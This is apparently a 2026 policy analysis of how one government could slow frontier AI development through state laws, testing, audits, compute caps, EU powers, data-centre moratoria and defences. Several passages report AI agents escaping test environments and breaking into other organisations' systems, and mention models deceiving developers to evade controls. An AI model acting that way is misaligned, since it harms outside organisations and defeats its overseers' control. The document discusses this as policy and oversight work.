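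The most important difference is whether a ban could achieve its purpose if other countries didn't join it. The American ban on supersonic flight could, because a sonic boom over France doesn't disturb anybody in Kansas. China could protect its electricity supply and financial system even if every miner moved to Texas, and Bush could keep federal money out of research he objected to even if Singapore paid for it. Leakage was a serious problem only for the encryption controls, because the US government wanted to prevent foreigners from using strong encryption. If the worry about AI is a system that escapes human control, AI is like encryption, since such a system could do as much damage from a data centre abroad. A country worried about AI's effect on its own jobs or electricity bills would find it much easier to act alone.

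### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily. According to Matuschak's notes on Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complains that the AI community treats a slowdown as impossible, useless or unthinkable, and argues that it is a more ordinary idea than they suppose. She also points out that people who build AI hope to create something like a god, while those who want to slow it down often propose very little.

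AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from studies of three of them: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease.

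AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, which would make it more tempting than any of the four technologies above. However, most of that benefit would go to the world as a whole, and no company could easily charge for a cooler planet, whereas an AI company can charge its customers. The case of geoengineering is therefore good evidence that governments sometimes leave a powerful technology alone for decades, but weaker evidence that companies would give up a profitable one.

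The project also collects only cases of restraint, by design. Those cases are enough to refute the claim that technology can never be restrained, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Someone arguing the opposite could make an equally long list of smuggled machines, leaked designs and abandoned bans. The four cases here have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one country's restrictions would look hopeless if the section covered only encryption and bitcoin, and easy if it covered only supersonic flight.

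A fairer test would define success in advance and then examine every major restriction that a leading country has placed on a technology since, say, 1945. Some kinds of evidence would still be easier to find than others. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products, but nobody can know how many supersonic airliners manufacturers might have built if airlines had been able to fly them from New York to Los Angeles.

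## What a government can require on its own

A government acting alone can regulate the developers on its territory, the foreign companies that want to sell there, the land and electricity that data centres need, and the people who use AI in its schools and workplaces. Limiting developers' own research could delay the next frontier model everywhere, but a rule on how schoolchildren use AI will hardly affect it.

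### The American state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same template to regulate frontier developers, so a company that complies in California has done most of the work needed to comply in the other two.

California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), including any later reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

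Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
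| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California law gives the state no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The attorney general can only sue for a fine. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue.

A company can also take risks without breaking the law. It writes its own safety plan, and losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies. A lawyer might dispute this because SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company judges that first.

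The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a bigger weakness. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for plans that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, probably used more. If so, the state laws would still cover Anthropic, but not most of the models it released in 2026. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and the laws will no longer cover it even though it is just as dangerous. From January 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but lawmakers would have to adopt them.

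These laws barely slow anyone down. They are useful mainly because they give governments information and because a company can face consequences for breaking promises in its published plan.

### Testing before release

President Trump's June 2026 executive order left testing of new models voluntary. Several members of Congress want to go further. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI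 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would place the most duties on the largest developers. They would have to undergo independent audits, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of the models they use internally, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

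Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). None of this was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

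The most detailed argument for compulsory testing comes from Anthropic, which would have to undergo it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that transparency laws were right for 2025 but are no longer enough, and that governments should treat frontier models as they treat aircraft. A qualified outside tester would check each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model or withdraw it from the market. Amodei wants safeguards to stop officials from using this power to reward friends, which seems wise after a confidential letter took Anthropic's models offline in June.

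A developer whose release was blocked or delayed could still use the model internally, including to build its successor. Amodei's proposal lists automated research among the risks to test for, but its remedy is still to keep the model from customers. To slow development, a government would have to require approval before a company used a model internally or before it trained one, which none of these bills seems to do.

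A ban that lasted a year could still slow a lab considerably by cutting its income. The ban helps less if people can download a Chinese model that does the same thing. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, so it says restricting closed American models reduces risk only temporarily.

### Audits and security

The value of an audit depends on the auditor's access. In the autumn of 2026, METR, which tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR a great deal of access, but in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence,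 but readers have to take a lot on trust.

Illinois will require audits, and a company must give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job. The company can't make payment depend on the result, but it can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, and it sends the state only a redacted copy of the final report. The auditor may therefore learn much more than the government does. The audits are adequate for checking whether a company keeps its promises, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it should stop training.

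Security standards are unusual because they could slow foreign labs more than domestic ones. IFP wants the government to write guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in its own facility, citing a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger one. That is cheap compared with a frontier model. A company might comply on paper while letting staff keep convenient workarounds, so inspectors would have to try to break in. Strict security would also slow the company's own researchers a little, since fewer of them could see the weights or one another's work. But if a foreign lab loses a source of stolen methods, it slows down too, which makes leakage negative.

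### A cap on research compute

A cap limits development directly. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would leave 15% of a company's compute for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean also explain how to check that a company is obeying it:

1. The company logs every job its chips do, with the hours, the type of chip, the person responsible and the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
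3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has not counted as capabilities research. It chooses these projects at random, in proportion to the compute they use.
4. An outside auditor checks the results.

The random sample would be quite good at catching large-scale cheating. Suppose a share p of the supposedly harmless compute is really going to capabilities research, and the auditor recognises such a project on sight:

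chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − p)³⁰

If p is 10%, the chance is 96%. If p is 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure but 97% over six, or about three months. The weak point is that the auditor might not recognise the project. A company could describe an experiment as safety research even if it also teaches the lab how to train better models, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely.

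A company might also do research on machines it left out of its accounts. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a lab that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%. By the earlier square-root rule, it would then progress almost a fifth faster than a lab that complied. The cap would still be worth having, because a lab using the 64% in their example would progress about twice as fast as one that complied.

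As a first step, they want companies to put these figures in their SB 53 safety plans, where a false statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is far too small to deter a company that expects to gain billions. They are right to want the figures in financial disclosures as soon as possible, because an executive who lies to investors risks much more.

Governments could base limits on measures other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and that each lab cross a limit only once it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Tying the limits to progress in safety is better than tying them to a date. But pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, so a regulator would need to give the other measures a lot of weight.

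A limit on the size of a single training run would be easier to write into law than a cap on all research compute, but it would also be easier to avoid. A lab can make progress by running many small experiments, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been within a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A cap on all research compute would have to apply to new companies too, or researchers could leave a capped lab and continue their work at a start-up.

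### Preparing to pace automated research

IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies a cap yet. Its 23 recommendations would let the government slow automated AI research later, and IFP considers them worth carrying out even if the danger never arrives. It wants any measure to focus on serious and irreversible harm, leave people free to use existing AI, and avoid penalising careful companies or creating a regulator that someone could abuse.

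A government first needs to find out what is happening inside the labs. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how much research they delegate to AI and how they divide their compute, but it wants Congress to require reports on how they manage the risks. It also proposes giving CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies.

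CAISI would then draw up guidelines on which events should trigger a shift of staff and chips away from automated research. IFP's examples include an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and one that designs a biological weapon that is cheap to make. Companies could argue about these thresholds now, before anybody knows which company will reach one first.

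IFP also wants better technology for checking how companies use their chips. A meter on a data centre's power supply might show whether the chips are training models or running them for customers, because training tends to produce large synchronised peaks in power use. A company could disguise training, though, by making its power use look steadier. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match what the company reported. These methods are immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

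This shortage matters much less for a country acting alone. IFP thinks the US government could probably enforce domestic limits today without new technology, because it can threaten companies with legal action, question their employees and seize their records, which it can't do to a lab in Beijing.

Not all of the recommendations would slow AI development. IFP also wants more electricity for data centres and faster approval to build them, so that the United States stays far enough ahead to be cautious. That makes sense if the government eventually uses its lead to slow down, but if it never does, the programme will have sped AI up.

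### Foreign companies that want to sell

The European Union has few frontier labs but a large market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum. The EU's AI Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold the American states use. The Act is therefore much more likely to cover models like the smaller Claudes.

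European rules would hardly slow development, whether developers avoided them or complied. A developer can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. It would lose European customers, but its research could continue in California, as OpenAI's did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. More developers would probably comply, because the European market is too valuable to give up over the cost of some tests.

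The Commission's first major test may concern what happens inside AI labs. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers told reporters that the AI Act exempts research, so it would not cover such experiments. If they are right, the EU has little power over dangerous experiments on models that a company has never sold, although it can punish the company for what it does sell.

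### Data centres

Local governments control land, and utilities control connections to the grid. They can enforce a moratorium on new data centres by refusing permits, and a company can hardly hide a data centre because the building is the size of several football pitches.

IFP counts 14 states considering moratoria on new data centres. New York has paused permits for the largest ones, and Texas stopped approving new grid connections pending an audit. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium because it did not exempt a locally supported project at a closed paper mill. A company can avoid a state's rules by building in another state, so most of these measures will move data centres without slowing the labs much. If many large states acted together, sites with enough power would become scarce.

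A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of additional AI computing power anywhere in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The Free Beacon, a conservative publication, compares the bill to unilateral disarmament and argues that it would let other countries surpass America's leading companies.

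The objection is strong if companies can take their chips elsewhere. Nvidia would sell the chips that American data centres could no longer use, and labs would rent them in Canada or the Gulf. But the bill's export ban is meant to prevent this. If it covered chips that go straight from Taiwan to other countries, foreign data centres would have trouble growing too. New chips would be scarce worldwide, and America's allies would resent it bitterly.

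Even without leakage, a moratorium works slowly because existing data centres keep running. Suppose a lab's compute would otherwise double every year. After one year of the moratorium it would have half the compute it had expected, and by the square-root rule its research would run at about 70% of the expected speed. After two years its research would run at about half the expected speed. A 15% research cap would slow Larsen and Dean's example lab to roughly half speed straight away. The lab could also delay the effect of a moratorium by moving chips from serving customers to research, so that ordinary users felt the shortage first.

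Another advantage of a cap over a moratorium is that the chips stay in use at home. Companies move them to serving customers or to safety work, so fewer become available to foreign labs. A moratorium is poorly suited to slowing frontier AI development. It makes more sense for people who object to data centres because of their own electricity bills.

### Schools and workplaces

In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for pupils in its elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Schools can block chatbots on their own networks and discipline children who use them in class, but a child can open the same chatbot on a phone at home.

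Employers are easier to watch because they keep records and employees can complain. The EU already forbids them to use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Governments can also pay employers to adopt AI more slowly. Amodei suggests tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job. China's guidelines on managing the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries have a similar aim.

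All these rules shape how people use AI. They would slow development only if they cost the labs a great deal of revenue, and pupils in New York account for little of it. The rules may still be good policy, because a city that wants children to learn to write can pursue that goal without China's cooperation and whether or not AI development slows.

### What American law allows

The president would have trouble imposing a research cap without Congress. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to collect information from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finished it. Limiting research would be a much bigger step than asking about it. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has explicitly required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power to decide a question of vast economic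 and political importance, and a cap on the country's most valuable new industry would surely qualify. A court might suspend the order within days, though AI Futures Project may be right that the government could require a slowdown with almost no preparation.

Free speech is a smaller obstacle to a cap on the chips and electricity a company uses to train models than to some other rules, because such a cap doesn't depend on what anybody says. A ban on publishing a model's weights is closer to the encryption controls of the 1990s, and a federal appeals court treated source code as speech in a case about those controls. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read, so judges may treat them differently from source code.

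Companies could also object to compulsory reports. In 2024 the same appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A count of chip hours is much more factual than those definitions, and a company's published opinion of its own catastrophic risks is somewhere in between.

Antitrust law constrains the companies more than the government. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, though the engineers said that price competition would make buildings unsafe. A court could likewise strike down an agreement between AI companies to train smaller models.

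On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks hard to win if public statements are the main evidence, because companies may jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them, and supporting a slower pace isn't the same as agreeing to one. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of talks that might lead to a real agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

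IFP supports a bill that would protect companies when they share information about threats such as distillation. As written, the bill would let a company raise that protection only as a defence, probably after expensive litigation, so IFP wants courts to dismiss lawsuits over such sharing promptly. Even with that change, the bill wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. A legal cap would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with its competitors.

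### What smaller countries can do

Most countries have no frontier lab to restrain. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based there. But if the British government capped DeepMind's research, Google could move much of it to California.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has concluded that his country should prepare for dangerous AI built by others. Asked in September about a former Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction, he said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must harden their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). In an October speech, he said that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories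 achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills.

In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office says the government will use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in public computer systems, after two pilots helped find and fix over a thousand. The government is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and preparing for an emergency in which AI agents act faster than officials can. It also promises to support British organisations that develop ways to verify what AI companies are doing.

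Better defences don't slow AI, but they reduce the harm a given model can do, and a country can build them without anyone's permission. They work best against threats like hacking, where defenders can use the same models as attackers. They are much less reassuring against a pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. Defence looks like a more complete answer to Narayan, who doubts that today's risks will become existential, than to someone who shares the researcher's fears.

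Smaller countries can also work through others. Britain hopes to broker an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, though the White House has told members not to make new global rules. Countries that host data centres for American or Chinese labs could let inspectors in, which any agreement between America and China would require. A few smaller countries have much more power than their size suggests. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to anyone, chip production would eventually grow more slowly everywhere. But the government would be giving up the main business of its most valuable company, and Washington would object at once.

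### The instruments compared

The entries in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Instrument | Whom or what it reaches | Likely leakage | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Large developers that operate in the state or country | Almost none, since developers give up very little | Negligible |
| Power to block a release | Developers at home and foreign sellers | Low at first; users may switch to foreign open models | Delays availability; slows development only if the ban is long or covers internal use |
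| Security standards | Developers at home | Negative if they stop theft | Slight at home, possibly larger abroad |
| Cap on research compute | Developers at home, wherever their chips are if the law says so | Low for about a year if chip controls hold, then rising | Large and immediate |
| EU market powers | Anyone who sells in the EU | Little development to leak | Small |
| State data centre moratorium | Sites in one state | High, mostly to other states | Small unless many states join |
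| National data centre moratorium | Sites in one country | High unless chip exports stop too | Small at first, large after about two years |
| School and workplace rules | Users | Little development to leak | Negligible |
| Stronger defences | The country's own systems | None | None, but they reduce the harm |
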